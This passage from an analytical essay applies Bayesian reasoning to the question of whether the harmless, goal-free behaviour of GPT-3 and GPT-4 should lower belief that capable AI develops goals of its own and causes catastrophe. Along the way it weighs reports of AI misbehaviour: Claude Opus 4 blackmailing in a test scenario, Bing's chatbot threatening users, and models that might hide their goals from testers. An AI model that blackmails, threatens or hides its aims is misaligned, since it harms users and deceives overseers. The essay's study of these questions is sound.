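An analogy with human evolution may have supported both C and A. As *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets it out, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people don't try to maximise the number of copies of their genes. So the one process we know of that created general intelligence produced creatures whose aims differ from those it selected for. This supports C if AI training is a process of the same kind. It also gives some support to A, because language models are trained by repeatedly adjusting a network to improve its performance, and perhaps any such process can instil goals.

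The second step is weaker than the first. Evolution selected animals for what they achieved in the world, while developers trained GPT-3 to predict the next word. Someone could accept the analogy for AI trained to succeed at tasks and still doubt that it applies to text prediction. Others reject the analogy more generally. In one version, evolution built human minds that then gained abilities far faster than evolution could have supplied them, and some people infer that AI training will also produce something inside the system that improves faster than the training does. Pope rejects that inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

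A reply in the discussion of *the evolution argument sucks* suggests comparing AI training to what a person learns in one lifetime rather than to evolution. A brain starts out partly random and learns from prediction and reward, and its data include a great deal of language, so it is closer to how language models learn. The writer adds that this comparison leads to different conclusions and that experiments on language models are better than either analogy. The comparison doesn't obviously remove the support for C, since people who learn this way do end up with lasting goals. It counts more against the idea that such goals will have little to do with the training.

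What should happen to C if someone relied on the evolution analogy and then gives it up? Suppose a reader gives the analogy a 0.5 chance of being sound. The reader gives C 0.95 and A 0.7 if it is sound, and C 0.65 and A 0.3 if it isn't. Within each case, C and A are independent. Averaging the two cases gives C 0.8 and A 0.5, the same as the first reader.

| | Analogy is sound | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
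| Before E | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| After E | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| After E, with the analogy given up | 0 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

E also lowers the probability of the analogy, because the analogy had made the failed prediction more likely. If the reader then drops the analogy entirely, the probability of C falls to 0.57. The first reader, who had the same starting figures but no shared support, ended with a probability of 0.67 for C.

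It is therefore risky to defend C by saying that the comparison with evolution never applied to AI training. This explains why language models were a poor test, and it makes E weaker evidence against C. But it also removes one of the reasons for believing C, and in this example that lowers C's probability more than weakening E raises it. The narrower reply, that the comparison fails for text prediction but holds for systems trained to achieve results, keeps more of C's support, but it commits the defender to expecting goals in those systems.

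### What happens to the catastrophe claim

Many people in this debate state a probability for the catastrophe claim, D, but not for C. Suppose the first reader gives D a probability of 0.5 if C is true and 0.05 if it is false. Before E, the probability of D is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.41. After E lowers the probability of C to 0.667, the probability of D is 0.35. E halves the odds on C but lowers the probability of D by only six percentage points. With the same two conditional probabilities, the second reader's probability for D falls from 0.19 to 0.09.

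The change in D's probability is the change in C's probability multiplied by the difference that C makes to D, here 0.45. More generally, Roche and Shogenji prove in *Dwindling Confirmation* that support passes along a chain if the first item affects the last only through the middle one, a condition known as screening off. Without that condition, support may not pass along. For example, drawing a heart from a pack of cards makes it more likely that the card is a red jack, and a red jack is more likely than a random card to be a diamond, but a heart can't be a diamond. Even with screening off, support gets weaker at each step unless one item in the chain logically implies the next. This holds on all thirteen measures of support they consider. Here E supports the claim that C is false, which supports the claim that D is false.

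Someone whose overall estimate of risk hardly changed after GPT-4 may not have ignored the evidence. A critic who sees only the move from 41% to 35% can't tell whether C fell by a reasonable amount. It would be fairer to ask what the person now thinks of C and how much D depended on it. If the person also fears catastrophe from people misusing AI, and gives D a probability of 0.3 even if C is false, D falls only from 0.46 to 0.43. That is also consistent, but it means a large part of their case for D never depended on C.

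It becomes an excuse when someone says that C is the main reason to expect a catastrophe, admits that the models were a good test, and still leaves D unchanged. With A at 0.9 given C, the first reader's D should fall from 0.41 to 0.18. Another way to cheat is to lower C but raise a different probability to compensate, without saying so. To keep D at 0.41 with C at 0.667, the first reader would have to raise the probability of catastrophe without C from 0.05 to 0.23. There could be good reasons to raise it, but E isn't one of them.

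The screening-off condition can also fail because of E itself. If C is true despite E, the test was unfair, possibly because people failed to notice goals that were there, and unnoticed goals are more dangerous. Suppose the person who gave each of the four conditions a probability of 0.8 also thinks that, if C is true, D has a probability of 0.7 when observers would miss a model's goals and 0.45 when they would notice them. Before E, the probability of D given C averages 0.5. After E, the probability that observers would miss the goals, given C, rises from 0.20 to 0.34, which raises the probability of D given C to 0.53. The overall probability of D then falls from 0.41 to 0.39, rather than to the 0.37 that the simpler calculation would have given. This argument doesn't justify leaving the probability of C unchanged.

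## What else the language models showed

E covers only part of what people learned from the language models. The calculations so far took the models' broad capability as given, assuming it surprised everyone equally. They also left out that the models understood well what people meant and valued, and that developers found it fairly easy to make them friendly in ordinary use. Each of these facts could change the probability of C or D on its own.

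### Evidence that works by another route

In Strevens's imaginary Newstein example, an observation refutes the combination of a theory and an auxiliary assumption, but it also changes the theory's probability for a reason unrelated to the refutation. The theory's final probability therefore doesn't show how much blame the theory took for the failure.

Suppose a friend tries the baker's recipe in the rented oven and reports that the cake came out flat and that the recipe once won a national prize. The baker thinks a prize is twice as likely if the recipe is right as if it is wrong. The flat cake lowers the odds on the recipe from 9 to 4.28, and the prize raises them to 8.55, a probability of 0.895. Someone who saw only the change from 0.900 to 0.895 might wrongly think the baker had ignored the flat cake.

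A failed prediction sometimes raises belief in the theory. Dorling's example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested whether magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. In Dorling's telling, the result matched the prediction except that it was off by a factor of two. The calculation was too simple to hide a mistake, and nobody could think of a disturbance that would explain the gap, so physicists attributed it to some unknown cause, although the odds against such a cause had been at least 1,000 to 1 before the experiment. They still took the experiment as strong support for the theory, and relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing factor.

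They were right to do so. If the theory was true, the result required the unknown cause, which had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing. If the theory was false, the result matched its prediction so closely only by coincidence, and Dorling puts the chance of that at considerably less than 1 in 1,000. If that chance was 1 in 100,000, the experiment multiplied the odds on the theory by about 100. This generously assumes that the unknown cause, if it existed, would produce roughly the observed result. If it had only a 1 in 10 chance of doing so, the odds would still have risen tenfold.

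No experiment can support a theory under every possible result. If the physicists had learned only that the prediction was wrong, they should have lost some confidence in the theory. They gained confidence because the result was close to the prediction, and other wrong results would have counted against the theory. Dorling compares this to Marx correctly predicting an unlikely revolution but getting the date wrong.

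Defenders of C could try a similar argument. The classic writers expected very capable AI when many people thought the idea absurd. Capable AI did arrive, though without the goals they expected. Whether this helps C depends on how surprising the capability was for someone who denied C.

### Capability came early

Let k be the probability of such capability by 2023 if C is true, divided by its probability if C is false. If r is 1, and k is the same whether or not the models were a fair test, the earlier formula gains one factor:

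o′(C) = k × P(not-A) × o(C)

Suppose critics of AI risk as a group gave this capability half the probability that proponents did, and we use that ratio to estimate k. Then k is 2, and the first reader's odds are 4 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 4, so their probability for C doesn't fall. The second reader trusted the test more and would need a k of 5 to keep their probability for C from falling.

| k | First reader: C after E | Second reader: C after E |
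|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 1.25 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.30 |

Some forecasts do show a gap of about this size. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 topic experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) estimated the chances of various events. The questions about AI included three on scores in tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and one on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Across these four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters also tend to be more sceptical about AI risk, so a critic-to-proponent ratio of one half might seem too favourable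 to the critics.

But these forecasts were made two years after GPT-3, about later developments. They also compare superforecasters with experts, not people who deny C with people who accept it. Across all the questions whose answers are now known, the institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their view of existential risk. Those questions also covered climate technology and weapons, so a correlation limited to AI questions might not show up in the overall result.

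A follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, comes closer to the right comparison. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. By the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%. Yet the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups disagreed about, among other things, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, which is close to C. Progress in many AI capabilities did not seem likely to change either group's mind much about the risk.

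The study took place after GPT-4 came out, so the sceptics may have raised their expectations because of it. The concerned group also expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Still, the study shows that people can disagree by a factor of more than 100 about the danger while agreeing that very capable AI is coming.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey of 421 people. Those who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. This is weaker evidence about k, because the survey divided people by their timetables and included few sceptics. Three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

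Leading proponents did not foresee the language models either. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Anyone who believed that should have been very surprised by a harmless program that understands English.

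Some proponents had expected powerful AI sooner and by a different method. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Yudkowsky thought in 2001 that his own small team would probably build an AI surpassing humans by about 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement who would need some key insights but little computing power. GPT-3, released in 2020, instead came from a great deal of data and computing power. The forecast of AI by about 2008 deserves little credit for anticipating GPT-3 because it relied on the wrong method.

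Using critics' forecasts to estimate k is also a problem because we need the probability of early capability given that C is false, and those forecasts depend on much else the critics believed. Many critics dismissed AI risk because they thought capable AI was centuries away. That view is compatible with C, which concerns what capable AI will be like, not when it will arrive. Karnofsky and Drexler, who gave reasons to doubt C itself, both took very capable AI seriously.

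C and early capability could be linked, for example if general intelligence is simple and its simplicity makes both early capability and goal pursuit more likely. But the record doesn't support a k of 2. A value near 1 seems best. A k of 1.25, which allows generously for such a link, would leave the first reader at 0.71 and the second at 0.10.

Early capability has a clearer effect on D. If powerful AI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it. Suppose this raises the first reader's probability of catastrophe, given C, from 0.5 to 0.6. Even if the probability of C stays at 0.667, the probability of D rises from 0.35 to 0.42, slightly above its value of 0.41 before the surprise. D can legitimately recover this way, provided the person says the reason is the shorter time and not the missing goals.

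### A good grasp of what people mean

Older discussions of AI risk often featured a machine that took its instructions too literally. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the genie gets her out by throwing her. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI.

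Matthew Barnett, who later wrote the Mechanize essay with two others, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 should have made people at MIRI more hopeful. They had written a good deal about value identification, the problem of specifying a function that rates any outcome roughly as people would. People care about too many things for anyone to write this function out by hand. Barnett thought MIRI had expected it to be hard to specify the function and, separately, hard to get an AI to care about maximising it. He took GPT-4 as evidence that the first problem was easier than MIRI had thought, because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what the user intended.

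MIRI's side replied that understanding human values had never been the disputed point. In their view, any sufficiently capable AI would work out what people want, and the hard part was making it care. Soares had long said that most of the problem was pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and that choosing the target was a small part.

This reply partly misses Barnett's argument. He agreed several times that MIRI had never expected AI to be unable to understand values. He argued that people could now access that understanding and use it. An AI that merely understood values might lie about them or stay silent, but anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer. He also pointed out that in Bensinger's essay about a genie that "knows but doesn't care", the genie cares a great deal about the function its programmers gave it and is indifferent only to what they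 meant.

Barnett seems to be right about the history. The broom floods the room because Mickey's instructions left things out, which is a failure of specification. One reader who later reviewed Barnett's post remembered a similar change of mind. According to this reader, people in 2007 thought only a superintelligence could extract human values in a usable form, and that by then it would be too late.

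GPT-4 showed good judgement about the kinds of situations that people describe to a chatbot, but it is less clear how far this success extends. A powerful system that searched for whatever outcome its function rated highest might find very strange outcomes, where a small error in the function could be disastrous. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and notes that Yudkowsky's parable requires only the judgements an ordinary person would make. But ordinary people's judgements have never had to withstand such a search. Even a perfect function would not help solve MIRI's other problem, making a system care about that function.

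The models' grasp of values is almost no evidence for or against C. An AI with its own goals would need to understand people to deal with them, and a text predictor without goals needs to understand them to predict what they write, so the Bayes factor is about 1. GPT-4 carried out people's intentions instead of pursuing its own, which does count against C, but E already includes most of that evidence.

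D is different because a catastrophe could also come from a goal that people supply and the machine takes too literally. Barnett restated his argument a year later with this in mind. He wrote that many people around 2015 expected developers to give an AI a specific goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and the AI to pursue it to a ruinous extreme. Language models generally don't treat instructions that way, which makes D less likely whether or not C is true. Suppose the first reader lowers the probability of catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.45 given that C is true, and from 0.05 to 0.03 given that it is false. With the probability of C at 0.667, the probability of D falls from 0.35 to 0.31.

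The early arrival of language ability also helps here. This early progress leaves people less time to prepare, but it gives them a better tool for the work. If a machine had learned to understand English only shortly before it became dangerous, as some at MIRI seem to have expected, there would have been little time to use that understanding to make it safe.

### Friendly in ordinary use

The further training that made GPT-4 a polite and helpful assistant worked for most users most of the time, despite the misbehavior of Bing's chatbot. How much this should reassure anyone is an open question.

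C includes the qualification "unless someone prevents it". Early attempts at prevention mostly went well, using fairly simple methods. If prevention were extremely difficult, one might expect them to have gone badly, even with weak systems. The models' friendliness is therefore evidence about D at least as much as about C. Someone can believe that capable AI tends towards goals of its own and also conclude from GPT-4 that this tendency is easier to control than it had seemed. As Barnett and colleagues point out, Yudkowsky and Soares had not predicted that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly.

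Yudkowsky and Soares argue, on the other side, that good behaviour is noisy evidence, because training for friendly answers produces friendly answers whatever else is going on inside the model. Suppose the training shaped either the model's aims, if it has any, or only its outward behaviour. Suppose also that the model would behave well in ordinary use with probability 0.99 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. Good behaviour then favours the first, more reassuring explanation by only 1.1 to 1, while bad behaviour would have favoured the second by 10 to 1.

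Friendly chatbots are weak evidence of safety, although hostile ones would have been strong evidence of danger. Anyone who would have become much more worried if GPT-4 had regularly threatened its users should be slightly less worried because it didn't. Treating hostility as evidence of danger but friendliness as no evidence at all would break the rules of probability.

For illustration, suppose the models' friendliness multiplies the odds on C by 0.9 and lowers the probability of catastrophe given C by another 0.05. Both effects should be small, because friendliness overlaps with facts already counted. The models would not have seemed friendly if they had constantly pursued their own aims, or very helpful if they could not tell what people meant.

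### Counting all the evidence

A person's probabilities should take account of everything they know that bears on the question, including evidence that points the other way. Philosophers call this the requirement of total evidence. The next table shows what happens when the first reader breaks this rule, using the illustrative figures above with k at 1.25.

| What the first reader counts | C | D if C is true | D if C is false | D |
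|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Early capability only | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Missing goals, grasp of values and friendliness | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| All four | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Without saying anything false, a person can argue that catastrophe is now more likely than not by mentioning only that AI became capable early, or that the probability is about one in four by mentioning only the other three facts. Counting all four facts puts D at 0.36, somewhat below its starting value, and C at 0.69, close to the 0.67 that results from counting only the missing goals.

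The three further facts change the probability of C little because they are mostly about other questions: early capability is about timing, the grasp of values is about specifying goals, and friendliness is about how well training works. They affect the probability of D a good deal more.

Choosing among forecasts has the same effect as choosing among facts. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* labels its examples of poor predictions as cherry-picked and says that a fuller survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky's record. Readers can therefore treat these failures as much weaker evidence about him as a forecaster than the same number drawn at random. The same discount applies to a list of conversations chosen because they were friendly or alarming.

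## Prior probabilities that make keeping the core reasonable

The other facts about the language models hardly change the probability of C, so how confident a person should now be in C depends almost entirely on E and their priors. So far we have started from someone's priors and worked out how E should change them. We can also work backwards and find the priors that let a person accept E and still think C more likely true than false. The probabilities for AI claims below are again illustrations.

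### The thresholds

C is more likely true than false when its odds are above 1. Dorling's formula divides the old odds on C by 1 + r × o(A), so C ends at one half or higher only if

o(C) ≥ 1 + r × o(A)

When r is 1, this becomes

P(not-A) ≥ P(not-C) / P(C)

The left side is the probability the person gave to the test being unfair before seeing the result. Someone who started with C at 0.6 must have given an unfair test a probability of at least 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. The next table gives the minimum for other starting points. Its last column uses the moon's value of r.

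| Prior of C | Minimum P(not-A), r = 1 | Minimum P(not-A), r = 0.5 | Minimum P(not-A), r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.038 |
| 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.015 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Someone who started below 0.5 can't meet the condition at all, because doubting the test only limits how far C falls.

The condition is easy to meet for someone who was already confident in C. A fair test needed four assumptions to hold. If they are independent and equally likely, someone who started with C at 0.8 could have been 93% sure of each assumption and still kept C at 0.5. Someone who started at 0.6 could have been no more than 76% sure of each to do the same.

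Whether the core survives depends on more than how far its prior probability exceeds the auxiliary's. With priors of 0.9 for C and 0.88 for A, the two are almost equally probable, yet C stays above 0.5, at 0.52. With priors of 0.6 for C and 0.4 for A, the gap is much wider, but C falls to 0.47. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan (1997), in *How about Bust?*, a hostile account of the Bayesian approach, is therefore not quite right to describe its advice as keeping the core so long as it is "vastly more probable" than the auxiliary.

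One half is also only a convenient cut-off. Someone deciding whether to pay for safety research might care whether the probability of C is above 0.1. Multiplying the right side of the first inequality by the odds of a different cut-off gives the condition for that cut-off. For 0.1, those odds are one ninth. The second reader, who started with C at 0.3, put the probability of an unfair test at 0.2 and ended with C at 0.08. To keep C above 0.1, they would have needed to put the probability of an unfair test at 0.26.

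### Which results survive a change of inputs

The first reader's priors could have been less favorable to C without bringing it below one half. With r at 1, they could have trusted the test as much as 0.75 instead of 0.5, or started with C as low as 0.67 instead of 0.8, and still ended at one half. If they had started with C at 0.75 and trusted the test at 0.6, they would have ended at 0.55. The verdict on the second reader depends even less on the exact numbers, since no value of A or r could have brought C above one half.

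People with priors in between are in a weaker position. Someone who starts with C at 0.7 and A at 0.6 ends with C at 0.48 if r is 1 and at 0.57 if r is 0.5. Nobody knows r well enough to choose between those figures, so this person should say that C is about as likely as not.

The thresholds also assume that E could not happen if C and A were both true. Suppose instead that E was one ninth as likely in that case as in the other three. The threshold for someone starting at 0.6 falls only from 0.67 to 0.63. For someone starting at 0.8 it falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and for someone starting at 0.9 it disappears. That person starts with odds of nine to one on C, and E can lower them by at most a factor of nine, to even, however good the test was. So the exact probability of E given C and A matters most to the thresholds of people who are most confident of C.

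Another assumption matters more to the first reader. The psychologist Gershman, who uses Strevens's formula to explain why people's beliefs resist contrary evidence, calls it the consistency assumption. The formula requires the observation to be practically certain if the core is true and the auxiliary false. This could easily fail for language models, because a poor test of C might still have revealed goals now and then if C was true. If E was only 0.8 times as likely under a true C and an unfair test as under a false C, the first reader would end at 0.62. If it was 0.5 times as likely, they would end at exactly one half.

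Gershman defends the assumption as a description of how people think. In experiments, people prefer a few explanations that make the observation nearly certain over many that make it only possible. This preference helps explain why C's defenders feel safe, but it isn't evidence about whether a poor test would have shown nothing.

When C and A are linked, the prior needed to keep C above one half depends on the probability of an unfair test given C. For Omohundro's broad version of C, where we put A at 0.9 given C, the prior must be at least 0.91. For Ruthenis's version, where we put A at 0.3 given C, a prior of 0.59 is enough.

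### Three meanings of dogmatism

Critics often call people dogmatic for keeping a belief after a failed prediction. They may mean that the person was certain from the start, had a high but movable prior, or changed the prior after seeing the result. Of these, only the high but movable prior is reasonable.

If we are certain of C, its prior is 1 and its odds are infinite, and they stay infinite whatever we divide them by. E then reduces the probability of A to zero, and we have to blame every later failure on some other assumption. Lakatos recommended something similar as a rule for research. As Hartmann summarises it, a research programme has a hard core that scientists should not touch and a protective belt that they may modify. A scientist can follow this rule without being certain of the core. But deciding to work on a theory is not evidence for it, so taking C for granted in research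 does not justify giving it a probability of 1.

In *Bayes and Beyond* (1997), the philosopher Geoffrey Hellman offered a different basis for the protective belt. According to *Beyond Bayesianism* (1999), a reply to Hellman, he claimed that Bayesian reasoning can explain why scientists do well to blame auxiliaries rather than well-confirmed theories. This protection comes from the theory's probability, so it can run out. Suppose someone starts with C at 0.99, which is odds of 99. If C fails two independent tests, each trusted at 0.9, and r is 1, the odds fall to 9.9 and then to 0.99, slightly below even. *Beyond Bayesianism* objects that Hellman also needs a reason to expect priors to lie in the range his explanation requires. The thresholds show which priors are needed but give no reason to hold them.

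Laudan rejects the whole approach. One of Hellman's examples was the orbit of Uranus, and Laudan replies that Adams and Leverrier did more than decide that Newton was probably right. They looked for a new assumption that would explain the orbit, then for independent evidence of the planet they had assumed. Laudan thinks it is reasonable to deflect blame from a theory only after such a search succeeds. He complains that Bayesians can leave the anomaly "dangling" and that no single anomaly could ever force them to give up a deeply entrenched theory.

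The last complaint is wrong as a general claim. If r is 1, someone who starts with probabilities of 0.9 for C and 0.99 for A ends with 0.08 for C after one failure. His point about the search is better, since assigning C a probability of 0.67 doesn't explain why the models had no goals, and a defender who never looks for the explanation is doing poor science. But people need some opinion to bet on while the search goes on, and the Bayesian calculation is about such bets. In 1845, before anyone had seen Neptune, an astronomer could reasonably have bet on Newton.

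Gershman argues that resistance to contrary evidence need not be irrational when it comes from a high prior that can still move. In one of his examples, Weber and Crocker found in 1983 that people changed a stereotype more when the traits that contradicted it were spread over many members of the group than when a few members had them all. People set a few very unusual members aside as a special type. A believer in C can easily set language models aside in the same way, because they share one method.

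The same reasoning can protect bad beliefs. Gershman describes how people who deny the Holocaust have to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. They might claim that the missing people emigrated, then that the immigration statistics are false, and then that somebody had a reason to falsify them. Each extra assumption should lower the theory's probability. The same applies to a defense of C that needs the models to have been too weak, to have hidden their goals, and to have fooled every tester. C would lose much less probability if its defense needed only one of these assumptions.

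Changing a prior after seeing the result is different, because the person's belief then no longer depends on what they saw. Suppose someone gave C and A a probability of 0.8 each in 2019. After E, their probability for C should be 0.44. If they now remember always having given A about 0.3, the same formula gives 0.74 for C. The calculation is correct, so detecting the change requires a record of what they said beforehand, or a check on whether they also use the new figure when it is inconvenient.

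### A test for consistent doubt

Doubting the test makes E count less against C but, as Strevens noted, it would also have made the opposite result count less in C's favor. To see by how much, suppose E has probability 0.1 if C and A are both true and 0.9 otherwise, and C has a prior probability of 0.8.

| Prior of A | C after E | C if the models had shown goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.785 | 0.88 |
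| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

If A has a prior probability of 0.5, E has probability 0.5 if C is true and 0.9 if C is false, so observing E lowers the odds on C from 4:1 to 2.2:1. Observing goals instead would have had probability 0.5 if C is true and 0.1 if C is false, and would have raised the odds to 20:1. If A had a prior probability of 0.1, observing goals would have multiplied the odds by only 1.8, rather than 5.

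Someone might say that GPT-4 was hardly a test at all and that C therefore stays at 0.785. If they would have moved to 0.95 had GPT-4 spent 2023 pursuing aims of its own, they are using 0.1 for A when the news is reassuring and 0.5 when it is alarming. With A at 0.5, E has a 58% chance of occurring, so before looking at any evidence, this person expects to become more confident of C, ending at 0.86 on average.

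Yudkowsky himself wrote one of the best-known statements of the rule this breaks, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The rule is that the probability a person holds now must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each is. He takes his example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their judges reasoned. The judges took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they took a good life as proof too, because they believed witches try to seem virtuous. Either inference might persuade someone who heard it alone, but they can't both be right.

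The rule requires the two possible changes in C to balance after each is multiplied by the probability of the observation that causes it, so the changes themselves can differ in size. With A at 0.5, E lowers C by 0.11, and finding goals would have raised it by 0.15, but both products are 0.064. Lowering A to 0.1 cuts trust in the test to a fifth, which also cuts each product to a fifth, or 0.013.

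A person can therefore reasonably react very differently to the two results if there is a reason for the difference. Suppose false signs of goals are very rare, so that E has probability 0.99 instead of 0.9 whenever C and A are not both true. If A has probability 0.1, E lowers the probability of C only to 0.78, but signs of goals would have raised it to 0.98. Holt's experiment was this kind of test because it was more likely to miss an effect than to show a false one.

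Gershman describes an experiment in which people had a reason of this kind. Dorfman and colleagues had them choose between two imaginary mines that yielded either gold or rocks. Some were told that a tycoon would sometimes secretly replace whatever was in the mine with gold, and others that a bandit would sometimes replace it with rocks. Since the tycoon might have planted any gold they found, rocks were better evidence about the mine, and gold was better evidence when the bandit might have planted rocks. People were too optimistic overall, but they correctly learned more from rocks when there was a tycoon and more from gold when there was a bandit.

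So it matters why someone doubts the test. If they doubt it because developers trained the models to seem friendly, the training resembles the tycoon. It explains friendly behaviour but not threats, so threats can count for more. If they doubt it because a language model only imitates human writing, threats are nearly as easy to explain as kindness, since human writing contains plenty of both. They then can't dismiss GPT-4's good manners as imitation and also treat Sydney's threats as evidence of what the model wanted.

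### Both sides under the same test

Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics at Mechanize disagree largely about whether someone is failing this test. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares call friendly behaviour noisy evidence but accept a list of alarming episodes as what their theory predicts, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model. These episodes come from later systems than those E covers, but we can check the reasoning in the same way.

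Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason for the difference. They argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that we should judge an AI by how it behaves in unusual conditions. This is consistent as long as good behaviour in those conditions would reassure them.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss one such case in *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, from the same supplement. Some Claude models resist attempts to make them harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this is strong evidence that the models care about harmlessness, since a model that cared about some brittle stand-in for it would resist too. That is a fair point, but blackmail in a test scenario also has competing explanations, such as the model playing out a familiar kind of story. They also write that current models are not coherent across all contexts. If so, a single episode, whether alarming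 or reassuring, is poor evidence of a model's lasting goals. They may have good answers for each episode, but they can't ask for competing explanations only when the behaviour is good.

The same standard applies to the critics. Barnett and colleagues treat the millions of ordinary conversations that people have with AI every day as direct evidence, which means placing a lot of trust in those conversations as a test. The second reader trusted the test at 0.8 and, with the likelihoods in the table above, falls from 0.3 to 0.11 on E. If the models had shown lasting goals, this reader would have had to rise to 0.76, so anyone this reassured by the models' behaviour should have been prepared to become alarmed if the models had behaved differently.

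Barnett and colleagues give three reasons for not being alarmed by the worrying episodes. The first is that they are rare, which is a good reply, because lasting goals would produce a steady pattern rather than a few episodes among millions of conversations. The second is that the behaviour is human and not alien. That may answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who predict alien drives, but it doesn't answer C, since a humanlike wish to survive would still be a goal of the system's own. Third, they think that strange behaviour on inputs designed to trip models up reveals little about future AI, because they see no reason to expect future AI to be in surroundings that select its inputs that way. But an ordinary chat doesn't much resemble the work of a very powerful AI either, so the same reasoning would also give less weight to the models' friendly behaviour.

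### Changes of mind that one can foresee

The rule about averages also limits how far people should expect to change their minds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked out these limits in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). A person should never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will later grow x-fold. If someone at 10% thought it 60% likely that they would reach 20%, those cases alone would add 12 percentage points to the average, so they should already be at 12% or more.

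Carlsmith applies this to very low estimates of AI risk. The philosopher David Thorstad had once put the probability of catastrophe at 0.00002%, though he doubts that such estimates make good sense. Someone who really held that estimate should think there is at most a 0.01% chance that evidence will ever raise it above 0.2%. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of disaster. Someone at 99.99% should think it less than 1% likely that they will ever drop to 99%. The limits are looser for C. The first reader, who gave C a probability of 0.8, should have seen at most a 40% chance of ever dropping to 0.5.

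The likely direction of a change can be foreseen, though people often think it can't. In an example Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a sign a mile downstream will say if there isn't one. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of dying is 8%. They should expect to see no sign, which would raise their estimate to 10%. They can't adopt the 10% now, because the sign might still appear and reduce the risk to zero.

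The first reader was in the same position before GPT-3. The likelihoods in the table gave them a 58% chance of seeing E, so they should have expected their probability of C to fall. They had no reason to lower it in advance, because the 42% chance of a larger rise balanced the likely fall. A defender of C may be truthful in saying they expected E, but they still have to lower their probability of C after seeing it.

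Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone who worried about AI offer to accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort", which is the same asymmetry as in Spee's courtroom. But he doesn't think people should keep their old estimates just for consistency. In a 2021 report he had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI arrived. He soon realised that he would expect to be much more frightened than that once it did, and he more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule, he should have thought a doubling no more than 50% likely. He considered whether new evidence could justify the change, and decided it was best to say "oops".

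A defender of C may lower their prior for A if they find a good argument that predicting text can't instil goals, and the argument was just as good in 2019. To revise the prior honestly, they should say that their old figure was a mistake, not that they had held the new one all along. They should then use the new figure when they assess alarming behaviour too.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. For someone who puts A at 0.1, a harmless model is weak evidence and should move them only from 0.8 to 0.785. In practice they may well move much further, then move back when the next model does something odd.

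Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, provide a test for this that adds up the squares of the changes in a person's probability. On average, the total should equal the fall in their uncertainty, which for a probability p is p × (1 − p). Someone who starts with C at 0.8 has an uncertainty of 0.16, so they should expect a total of at most 0.16 over a lifetime of evidence. A single swing from 0.8 to 0.4 already contributes 0.16. One such swing could be a reasonable response to strong evidence, but a person who swings this much with every new model and remains as unsure as before is almost certainly overreacting.

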